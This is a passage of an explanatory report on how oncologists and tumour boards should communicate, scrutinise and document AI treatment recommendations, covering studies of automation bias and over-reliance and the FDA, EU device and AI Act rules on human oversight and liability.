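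| "So it would grow again in about 18 after surgery and 22 after radiosurgery." | The same result can sound reassuring as 82 and worrying as 18, so the patient hears both. |
| "We can't tell from this which works better. Surgery might control the tumour in 17 more people out of 100, or in 9 fewer." | A gap of four sounds like a verdict. The range shows that the difference could go either way. |
| "Even if these figures are exactly right, we can't know which group you would be in." | Uncertainty about the model is separate from chance in the patient's own course. |
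| "Surgery means an anaesthetic and a wound, and you would usually still need radiation afterwards. Radiosurgery avoids the operation, but it works more slowly and gives us no tissue to test." | These differences don't appear in the percentages. A patient who chose surgery to avoid radiation would probably be disappointed. |
| "What would worry you most about each one?" | The answer may settle a choice that the figures can't. |
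| "How would you explain the choice to your family?" | The doctor can hear what the patient has understood and correct any mistake. |

The doctor should pause between these sentences and can show two icon arrays alongside the figures. The doctor should not shorten the explanation to "both work equally well", because Fiore and colleagues found no high-certainty evidence that the two treatments are equivalent for brain metastases. If the patient asks how much to trust the range, the doctor should add that it may be too narrow because it does not account for confounding by indication.

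If the board prefers one treatment, the doctor should say so and give the reason. Some patients want a recommendation, and a list of percentages doesn't give them one.

### Should doctors disclose every use of AI?

Patients disagree about whether they need to know that a doctor used AI. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools is his own business, while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Radiologists were also divided in *From resistance to reliance*, where ten of 18 thought patients should be informed and able to consent, and five thought this was unnecessary if a radiologist had reviewed the result.

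*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues for disclosure on practical grounds, because patients who know about the AI can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. Another argument is patient autonomy. A patient who agrees to an operation partly because a model ranked it first has not fully understood the advice unless they know about the model.

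The main argument against disclosure is that it could overburden patients and staff. Physicians in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* feared that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add paperwork. A bioinformatician in the same study asked whether surgeons should need permission for each type of suture. Disclosure may also suggest that patients have a choice when they don't. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* wondered what would happen to patients who refused AI if the hospital had no other way to treat them.

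The suture comparison works for software that tidies up a letter, but not for a treatment recommendation. A surgeon picks a suture after the patient has agreed to an operation, whereas a prediction of 82 against 78 may affect whether there is an operation. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* makes a similar distinction between routine grammar editing, which may not need individual disclosure, and risk estimates for a particular patient or AI-ranked lists of options, which do need it. This seems a sensible rule for tumour boards, whatever the law requires. A general notice could cover background uses.

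It is harder to decide whether to tell patients when the AI and the board disagree. Hearing about a disagreement can show the patient that the choice is close, and keeping quiet could damage trust if the patient later finds the AI's output in their records. On the other hand, conflicting advice confuses people, and some disagreements are due to chance, because a language model can give a different recommendation when it is run again on the same summary.

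Doctors should mention a disagreement between the AI and the tumour board if it helps the patient understand their own case. If a tested model recommends radiosurgery, the board favours surgery and both options are reasonable, the patient should hear both views and the board's reasons. If the model failed to account for an unstable spine, the board can record the error without presenting it as a second opinion. A hospital should set this rule in advance and apply it to agreements too. Otherwise doctors might mention the AI only when it supports them, and patients would come to think it always agrees with the doctors.

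### Patients who bring a chatbot's reading of their MRI

Some patients consult an AI before they see a specialist. *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* describes a woman who could not follow her husband's MRI report on the hospital's website and asked ChatGPT about it while they waited for his appointment. AI explanations can help, but perhaps less than one would expect. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomised 803 paid online participants to read either an original brain MRI report or a version simplified by AI. Understanding averaged 5.78 out of 7 with the simplified report and 5.61 with the original, and anxiety was almost identical in the two groups.

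The gain may have been small partly because about 82% of participants had a university degree and participants understood the original well. They were also reading about a stranger's brain, so the result is weak evidence of how anxious someone would feel on reading "enhancing mass" in their own report. People who understood more tended to be slightly more anxious, which is plausible if the news is bad.

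Chatbots often explain reports accurately. *Enhancing Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Report Comprehension in Spinal Trauma* cites a review of 60 MRI explanations in which only three were confusing or inaccurate. Its own test of spinal fracture reports detected no invented findings, but the researchers had written careful, specific prompts. A frightened patient may just paste in the report and ask what to do. The Freiburg test of chatbots on vestibular schwannoma showed that this question is much harder to answer.

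The doctor can first ask to see the chatbot's answer and the question the patient typed, because a question such as "Do I need surgery?" may have steered the answer. The doctor can then go through the scan with the patient, confirm what was right in the answer, correct what was wrong and point out any relevant information the chatbot could not have had. If the chatbot recommended a treatment, the doctor should explain why the board agrees or disagrees.

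A doctor who dismisses a patient's AI printout misses a chance to learn what the patient fears. A patient who arrives convinced that radiosurgery is the only safe option may have misread the risks of surgery, or may have good reasons for not wanting an operation. Most doctors seem to avoid being dismissive. Of the 524 people in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor, 58% described the doctor's reaction as collaborative or positive, 24% as neutral, and about 8% as dismissive or defensive.

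## When do specialists accept, question or override AI advice?

A doctor can harm a patient by accepting a wrong AI recommendation or rejecting a correct one. To find out how often each happens, researchers need to know what the doctor would have decided without the AI.

### Why acceptance rates say little

In an invented example, a doctor chooses between surgery and radiotherapy for 100 patients, then sees a model's recommendation for each one and can switch. Every case has a right answer that the researchers know. The doctor and the model make the same choice for 73 patients, and that choice is right for 63 of them and wrong for ten. They disagree about the other 27:

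| | Doctor switches | Doctor keeps first choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor starts wrong, AI is right | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Doctor starts right, AI is wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The doctor was right for 78 of the 100 patients before seeing the advice (63 + 15) and for 79 afterwards (78 + 6 − 5). The doctor's final choice matched the model's for 84 patients. A hospital that looked only at this 84% agreement might conclude that the model helped a lot, although the net gain was one correct decision.

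*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls the six switches to a right recommendation "correct AI reliance" and the five switches to a wrong one "over-reliance". *Adjust for Trust* (2025) turns such counts into rates. Here, the doctor's over-reliance rate was 33% (switching to 5 of 15 wrong recommendations) and the under-reliance rate was 50% (rejecting 6 of 12 right ones).

Suppose two colleagues start with the same 100 choices and also switch 11 times. One makes ten good switches and one bad one, ending with 87 right decisions, while the other makes one good switch and ten bad ones, ending with 69. All three doctors have the same acceptance rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise objects to measuring reliance by agreement with the AI, because agreement does not show when people were right or how the advice influenced them.

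The ten cases in which the doctor and the model are both wrong are easy to miss because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. The model's matching recommendation may also make the doctor more confident in the mistake.

The example also requires someone to know the right answer, and often no one does for a small, accessible brain metastasis. Researchers can therefore measure over-reliance only when the AI's advice is clearly wrong, such as radiotherapy alone for an unstable spine.

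### How ARCliDS changed radiation doses

Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, recorded doctors' decisions before and after they saw AI advice. The decisions were about radiation dose in lung and liver cancer, not whether to operate. The patients had response-adaptive radiotherapy, in which doctors check partway through treatment how the tumour and healthy tissue are responding and may change the dose for the remaining sessions.

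The software, ARCliDS (Adaptive Radiotherapy Clinical Decision Support), has two parts. For any dose per session, the first predicts the chance that the tumour will stay under control and the chance of a serious side effect, which is lung inflammation for lung patients and worse liver function for liver patients. The second part recommends a dose. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many choices and earns points according to their results. Here the results were the first part's predictions, and the basic reward was:

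reward = chance of control × (1 − chance of side effect)

For lung cancer, a dose received two extra points if the chance of control was above 70% and the risk of the side effect was below 17.2%. It received one extra point if it did not meet both targets but control was above 50% and the risk was below 50%. A dose with 75% control and a 15% risk would score 0.75 × 0.85 + 2, or 2.64. A higher dose with 78% control and an 18% risk would score 0.78 × 0.82 + 1, or 1.64. A small prediction error near the threshold could therefore change the recommended dose.

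Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023) based the predictions in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* on detailed data from only 67 patients with lung cancer and 71 with liver cancer. They generated 10,000 artificial patients to train the program's second part, which added training examples but no new information about how real patients respond. In validation, the AUC for tumour control was 0.73 for lung cancer and 0.74 for liver.

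Thirteen physicians and residents from cancer centres in Florida and Michigan took part in the 2025 study. Nine assessed eight past lung patients and eight assessed nine past liver patients, with four doctors doing both, which gave 144 decisions. For each patient, the doctor went through three steps:

1. Study the scans, treatment plan and records, then enter a dose for the remaining sessions and a confidence score from 0 to 5.
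2. See the AI's recommended dose and its uncertainty, a graph of predicted control and side effects at every possible dose, and charts comparing the patient with others.
3. Enter a dose and a confidence score again, and answer four questions about trust. The doctor could not go back to the first step.

| | Lung cancer | Liver cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 30 sessions of 2 Gy | 5 sessions of 10 Gy |
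| Dose the doctor could choose | 1.5 to 4 Gy per session | 1 to 15 Gy per session |
| Decisions changed after the AI's advice | 41 of 72 (57%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |
| Lowest and highest share changed by any doctor | 0% and 100% | 22% and 67% |
| Correlation between the gap from the AI's dose and the change made | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Agreement among doctors, before and after | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.12 and 0.20 |

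The correlations mean that doctors whose first dose was further from the AI's tended to change it more, mostly towards the AI's dose. Despite these changes, the average dose did not shift significantly in most tests grouped by doctor or by patient. Each group contained only eight or nine decisions, and increases and decreases can cancel out.

Agreement among the doctors rose, but only to about 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It could also have risen if they had all moved towards the same poor recommendation.

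In lung cancer, 31 of the 41 changes raised both predicted tumour control and predicted side effects, as a higher dose does. In liver cancer, 25 of the 34 lowered both. The training data may explain the difference. Treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 liver patients, so the model predicted a high chance of control at almost any dose, and lowering the dose seemed not to reduce it. One doctor wrote that "omitting last two fractions should be an option" and cut the dose for one patient from 7 to 4 Gy per session, close to the AI's 4.2 Gy. But a model with only four failures to learn from can hardly show how low a dose can safely go, so the doctor may have been responding to a gap in the data rather than to anything about the patient.

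The same doctor changed none of the lung doses, because of a specific objection rather than a general distrust of AI. The doctor wrote that several major trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, so "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations".

### Trust and transparency in the ARCliDS study

Trust was higher when the doctor's final dose was closer to the AI's, with correlations of 0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer. Part of this correlation comes from how trust was scored, because two of the five points came from a question about whether the doctor agreed with the AI's dose. One doctor changed no lung doses but gave every recommendation full marks for trust. Only the first answer to each question scored points, so ticking the first answer every time would also have given full marks.

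The graphs let doctors question a recommendation without rejecting the whole system. The doctors said they watched the predicted side effects closely, and some ignored the recommended dose and used the predictions to choose another. For lung cancer, some doubted the predictions because the predicted risk of side effects barely rose when the dose rose a lot. Every doctor saw the graphs, so the study could not measure how much the graphs contributed, although Niraula and colleagues call transparency essential.

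Niraula and colleagues also interpret the results as showing that decisions improved overall. They scored each changed dose with the basic reward formula, using the model's own predictions. The average score rose by 0.0011 for lung cancer and 0.0059 for liver cancer, on a scale from 0 to 1. These tiny gains are weak evidence of better decisions, because the developers trained ARCliDS to find doses that score well on this formula. Moving towards its advice would tend to raise the score whether or not patients benefited.

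The study found no evidence of over-reliance, but it could hardly have detected any. Nobody knew the right dose, so the researchers could count how often doctors changed their decisions but not how often the change was for the worse. The doctors also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Niraula and colleagues cite research in which medical professionals were more conservative with current patients than with past ones.

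### A tumour board that saw the advice last

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, researchers in Mainz, Germany, gave the registration forms of 17 current patients to two language models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b. Both are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so patient data did not leave the hospital, but larger models would probably do better.

The 8 to 12 board members did not know in advance which cases the models had processed. They discussed each case as usual and reached a decision before seeing the two recommendations. The ethics committee allowed them to change that decision only if a recommendation included a point they had overlooked or misjudged.

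The board changed one of 17 recommendations (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%). Gemma's output had included an incidental CT finding that nobody had followed up, and the board added an examination but kept the same treatment. Gemma's first-line treatment matched the board's in six cases (35%) and gpt-oss's matched in seven (41%). When a model's treatment differed, the board kept its own.

This does not show that the board was too sceptical, because it was probably right to reject some of the advice. Members considered the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings of Gemma and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss. The models sometimes treated a biopsy as removal of the tumour, or did not account for earlier radiotherapy mentioned on the form. In seven cases, gpt-oss suggested more tests instead of a clear treatment.

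Yet members thought the advice could improve the board's decision in 30% of ratings for Gemma and 23% for gpt-oss. They may have meant small improvements that the committee's rule did not allow, or they may have rated the advice generously. The researchers estimate that a study would need 240 patients to reliably detect an improvement in the board's recommendations.

The only useful result was a reminder, not a treatment recommendation. A brain tumour board could likewise use a model to notice that a patient takes blood thinners or has not had the whole spine scanned. The board can check these details in the records within minutes, even if the model's treatment advice is poor.

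### When the AI is deliberately wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* extends the definition to failing to act because the system gave no alert. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first opinion or figure one sees, whatever its source. Undue scepticism is rejecting good advice without a good reason. Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in the advice and counting how many people follow the incorrect advice.

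The clearest results come from radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
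|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The AI was simulated, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, so the figures cannot be used to predict how often a real product would mislead its users.

Doctors may also miss more when an AI misses something. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that they looked less at these cases. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, apparently describing the same study, reports that the test set had 60 mammograms,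 with 14 false negatives and 14 false positives. Treatment advice could have a similar effect. If a model recommends radiotherapy for a spinal metastasis without mentioning instability, a doctor may look less carefully for it.

The source of the advice may matter less than one would expect. In the experiments in *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Anchoring is one possible explanation, as people who have just read a diagnosis may look for features that fit it. Similarly, a doctor who first reads a recommendation for radiosurgery might notice that a metastasis is small before noticing how much the surrounding brain has swollen.

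Other specialists use AI too little. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, but relied little on either. In the paper's own experiment, mostly with nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. Asking people how much they trust advice is therefore a poor substitute for recording whether they follow it.

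Evidence from surgeons is less direct. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a test in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. The surgeons had apparently accepted some plausible but wrong reasoning until they saw the experts' answers. They were not asked to choose a treatment, so the test can't show how many patients the errors would have affected.

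A study on brain tumour radiotherapy suggests that specialists can also find fault where there is none. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists (Kamath, *24 MIDL*) judged whether changes to the outlines of a tumour or organ would make the radiation dose worse. They called 46% of equivalent outlines "worse" (Kamath, *Theme Correction*). If specialists review AI outlines in the same way, they will spend time correcting many that don't need it.

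*Engaging with AI* (2025) cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues of how machine-learning recommendations influence clinicians' choice of antidepressant. A similar rate of over-reliance would matter more in choosing between surgery and radiotherapy, because neither can be undone, whereas a doctor can usually replace an antidepressant that does not work.

It is unclear how well experience protects doctors from bad AI advice. Niraula and colleagues cite a skin cancer study in which faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, and a colonoscopy study in which experts were worse than non-experts at telling good advice from bad. A hospital therefore can't rely on seniority alone to catch a model's mistakes.

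### What specialists expect of AI advice

Surgeons set a higher standard for treatment advice than for diagnosis. In *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in Germany, most surgeons said they would accept an AI that confirmed diagnoses about as reliably as a senior surgeon. For treatment decisions, more than half wanted it to match or outperform a designated specialist. The stricter standard is reasonable because a wrong recommendation can lead directly to the wrong operation.

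*Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* reports that eight of 13 neurosurgeons had reservations about using a model to inform decisions about surgery. They worried mainly that the training data might be inaccurate or too narrow, since outcomes and treatment vary between hospitals. One feared that a model could label a patient inoperable and take away the family's hope.

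Radiotherapy staff already use AI to draft outlines of healthy organs, a narrower task than recommending treatment. HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool* describes interviews with 32 professionals at five English centres, who were overwhelmingly positive about this software. They review and correct each draft before using it. Their enthusiasm may not extend to treatment advice, because they can check an outline against the scan but have no similar way to check a recommendation to operate.

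At a lung cancer conference in 2026, a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist and a surgeon agreed that clinicians remain responsible for treatment decisions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026) adds that no AI tool is currently approved to determine lung cancer treatment. The medical oncologist, Mihaela Aldea, stressed the need to check that a patient resembles the people in the tool's training data.

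### Judgement before advice

The simplest safeguard is for doctors to record their own choice before they see the AI's. The Mainz researchers argue that this reduces the risk of automation bias, because the board reaches agreement before it knows what the models recommend. The record is also needed to tell whether doctors who switch after seeing the AI's recommendation make a better or worse choice.

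Bad AI advice can still mislead doctors who record their own choice first. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared the accuracy of people reading X-rays before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks and participants differed, so recording a choice first may not be the reason.

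The drawback is that doctors can become anchored to their first opinion. A surgeon who has just argued for resection in front of colleagues may find it hard to back down. The Mainz researchers acknowledge a similar problem. It would probably help if doctors wrote down their answers privately before the discussion. The ARCliDS doctors entered their first doses privately and still changed about half of them.

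### Explanations

The evidence that explanations help is mixed. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for imaginary patients. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses. Adding a simple explanation of which inputs had mattered most did not increase this influence, and doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not match their actual effect.

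In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with marks on the X-ray, and non-specialists benefited most. But all the advice was correct, so anything that made physicians more likely to accept it would have raised their accuracy. The same marks might have made wrong advice more convincing. Filippo Pesapane's team studied this danger in breast imaging, using an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases. Pesapane warns in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* that "a confident algorithm can also make an error more persuasive".

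The most useful explanation gives the doctor something to check. For example, a surgeon who is told "Radiotherapy, because the spine is stable" can look at the scan and disagree. A score such as "Radiotherapy, 87.46%" includes no reasoning the surgeon can check, and the decimal places may make it look more certain than it is.

Software can also recommend that doctors keep their own plan. Sun, Niraula and colleagues (2022), in *Precision Radiotherapy via Information Integration of Expert Human Knowledge and AI Recommendation*, developed a method for this using data from 67 lung cancer patients. It simulates many possible outcomes of the doctor's dose and the AI's to account for uncertainty in the predictions. It recommends the AI's dose only if the average outcome is significantly better (p < 0.05); otherwise, it recommends the doctor's.

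The doctor's plan is a sensible default, but with enough simulations, even a trivial difference between the averages would pass the test for statistical significance. It would be safer to require a minimum gain that matters to the patient.

### A required reason for an override

A hospital could also require doctors to give a reason when they override the AI. These reasons can identify problems for the developers to investigate, as the remark about earlier trials did when a doctor rejected the higher lung doses. Voluntary comments are not enough, because the doctors in that study left only 25 remarks for 144 decisions after seeing the AI's advice.

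Accepting the advice risks becoming the easier option. In the invented example, suppose the extra work leads the doctor to accept two more right recommendations and four more wrong ones. The doctor then makes eight good switches and nine bad ones, so the net gain of one good decision becomes a net loss of one. Pressure may also come from outside the hospital. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, surgeons may increasingly have to justify departing from an algorithm's advice.

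It would be fairer to require a short reason whenever the doctor's initial choice differs from the AI's recommendation, whether the doctor keeps that choice or changes it. A surgeon who abandons resection because the model recommended radiosurgery would then have to name the fact about the patient that changed the decision, rather than just cite the recommendation.

### A second specialist from the other discipline

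If specialists tend to favour the treatment they provide, a neurosurgeon may be too quick to accept a recommendation to operate, and a radiation oncologist too quick to accept one for radiosurgery. A specialist from the other discipline could challenge the recommendation. Doctors from different specialties may also respond differently to the same software. Niraula and colleagues cite a bladder cancer study in which AI improved oncologists' accuracy more than radiologists'.

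The person checking AI advice needs the relevant expertise. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues planted errors in an automated radiotherapy process to see whether staff would notice. Staff caught a large share of the errors at key steps, but none when uploading and approving the outlines, where the people doing the work had no training in checking them. Judging an operation takes different training from judging a radiation dose, so a specialist from each discipline should check the advice, whichever treatment the model recommends.

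The second specialist should form an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation or the first specialist's. Otherwise the first specialist's opinion could bias the second's, since the physicians in *Do as AI say* followed wrong advice from people as well as from an AI. Reviewing only the cases where the first specialist and the AI disagree would save time but miss every case where both make the same mistake. The hospital could also have the second specialist review a random sample of the cases where they agree.

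A hospital could test these arrangements on past cases before using them for current patients. It could adapt the design of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment in time-critical care in which 35 participants each saw 12 AI recommendations. Three were deliberately wrong, and these concerned borderline treatments so that the mistakes seemed realistic. For spinal metastases, researchers could choose cases in which surgery and radiotherapy look equally reasonable until someone notices that the spine is unstable. They could have the AI recommend radiotherapy alone, then count how many neurosurgeons and radiation oncologists notice the instability under each arrangement.

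## Who answers for the decision, and what has to be recorded?

A doctor who follows or overrides an AI recommendation remains responsible for the treatment. The company that made the software and the hospital that uses it may also have duties, many of which depend on whether the software is legally a medical device. If it is, a regulator or an independent assessor usually has to check it before the company can sell it.

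### When treatment software is a medical device

US law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the consultancy Innolitics has transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

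1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that recommends surgery or radiosurgery based on an MRI scan fails the first criterion, so it is a device. In a similar example, the FDA classes software that creates a radiotherapy plan from CT or MRI images as a device, even though a professional reviews the plan.

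If the developers changed the tool to work from the radiologist's written report, it could meet the first two criteria, because a report counts as medical information. It would still fail the third if it named a single treatment. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, as with software that directs a patient with chronic low back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon. That exception doesn't fit a small, accessible brain metastasis, for which two options are appropriate. A tool that listed both, even in order of preference, could meet the third criterion.

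The FDA also considers that a doctor making a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that advises on a patient who is losing the ability to walk would therefore probably fail the fourth criterion, even if it used only typed facts.

The fourth criterion is also difficult for complex models to meet in less urgent cases. In another FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is still a device because doctors cannot see which facts it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what influenced the recommendation. A program that applied NOMS to typed-in facts and showed each step would be much more likely to meet this criterion.

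The guidance does not mention general chatbots. Its criteria depend on what the software is intended to do, so a company that markets a chatbot to doctors for choosing cancer treatments would have to consider all four. It is less clear how they apply if a hospital buys a chatbot for writing letters and a surgeon asks it about a metastasis.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software is a medical device also depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. Software intended to inform the treatment of individual patients is a medical device, even if a doctor can review its reasoning. Under Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa, but it is in class IIb if a decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. A tool that chooses between brain surgery and radiosurgery would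 be in at least class IIb. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the European Commission has proposed changing Rule 11 to match the classes more closely to clinical risk.

| Tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an MRI scan and names surgery or radiosurgery | Device | Device, class IIb or III |
| Reads the radiologist's report, lists both treatments and shows the basis for each | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device |
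| Reads the report and advises on urgent spinal cord compression | Device | Device |
| General chatbot whose maker intends no medical use | Not addressed in the guidance | Not a device merely because a doctor uses it |

A tumour board can therefore use a chatbot that no regulator has checked for that purpose. The hospital has to check the chatbot itself or tell staff not to use it for treatment decisions.

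### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an independent body. Devices in classes IIb and III need this assessment, so the MRI tool would be high-risk. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the law firm Taylor Wessing considers the point settled.

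Article 14 covers human oversight. The maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* and an unofficial copy of the full text, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it performs unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
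- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For the MRI tool, the maker could state which tumours were in the training data, show the interval around each estimate, and let the board enter a different decision without extra steps. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but it does not require a second specialist to check a treatment recommendation.

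Oversight also does not replace testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data and accuracy.

The Act's duty on automation bias may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on makers, although the system's design and the setting where it is used both contribute to the bias. They also expect that a duty to enable "awareness" will be hard to enforce. The mammogram experiments support their concern, since even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. A board that sees the recommendation before discussing the case could meet the awareness requirement and still be misled.

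None of these duties applies to medical device software yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, a year after the original date. For the separate list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. The amendments were published on 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

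The amendments do not change the wording of Article 14, but the Commission can now limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to a product if other EU law on that product gives at least equal protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, so makers of medical software don't yet know whether Article 14 will apply to them in full.

If a company first sells a system before 2 August 2028, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A company might therefore put off a significant update to a model after an operation improves, to keep the product outside the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may affect public hospitals.

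Under the amended Article 4, hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of any AI system they use, including general chatbots. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

A hospital that builds its own treatment adviser on a general chatbot may take on the legal duties of a maker. The Act treats the hospital as the provider if it gives the chatbot a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original company must normally supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The hospital should check for this restriction before it starts.

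### When the doctor follows wrong advice

Who compensates an injured patient depends on national law and, in the United States, largely on state law. Neither the FDA guidance nor Article 14 settles the question. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that this failure caused the harm.

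Suppose a model recommends radiotherapy alone for a spinal metastasis, although the scan shows an unstable spine. The doctor agrees, and the vertebra collapses. The recommendation would probably be a weak defence for the doctor, because a competent specialist is expected to assess stability. The case is harder if the error was hidden, for example because the software had mixed up two patients' measurements. The patient might then have a claim against the maker, or against the hospital if it had ignored earlier reports of the fault.

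Claims against software makers will become easier in one respect in the EU. A revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A patient who claims that software harmed them will not have to prove negligence, but will still have to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A bad outcome after the software predicted a low risk does not by itself show a defect.

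### When the doctor overrides right advice

Suppose the model recommends surgery for a patient with spinal cord compression, the doctor gives radiotherapy instead, and the patient loses the ability to walk. Overriding the model is not negligent in itself; negligence still depends on whether a competent specialist could have made that choice with the information available. But the patient's lawyer can point to the model's recommendation, and a doctor who recorded no reason for rejecting it may struggle to defend the decision.

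The patient would also have to show that surgery would probably have prevented the harm. The Patchell trial provides some evidence for patients like those it enrolled, but there is much less evidence for a small brain metastasis that could be treated either way. Tumour regrowth after radiosurgery does not prove that the model's recommendation of surgery was right.

Experiments with members of the public suggest how jurors might react. In one published by Kevin Tobia and colleagues in 2021, about 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or non-standard treatment. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice.

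Following the AI was therefore safest for the doctor when it recommended what most doctors would have done anyway. This finding is of little help in cases where surgery and radiosurgery are both standard. The participants also gave their opinions individually online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case.

In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Overriding an AI's treatment recommendation might look equally bad in hindsight. The comparison is imperfect because other specialists can check whether an abnormality was on the scan but may never agree on which treatment was right.

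It is uncertain how courts would decide these cases. They cannot enforce Article 14 against makers of medical device software until 2028, when the duty begins to apply. Professional guidance can help a court decide what good practice is. In 2024, ESTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published a joint guideline on developing, validating and reporting AI models for radiotherapy. It is relevant to whether a hospital chose a well-tested model, but it can't establish when a neurosurgeon should reject a recommendation to operate.

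### What a tumour board should record

A good record lets someone reconstruct what the board knew when it made its decision. The invented example below uses the patient whose predicted tumour control was 82% after surgery and 78% after radiosurgery.

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Version 3.2, run on 14 May | Links an error to the version that made it |
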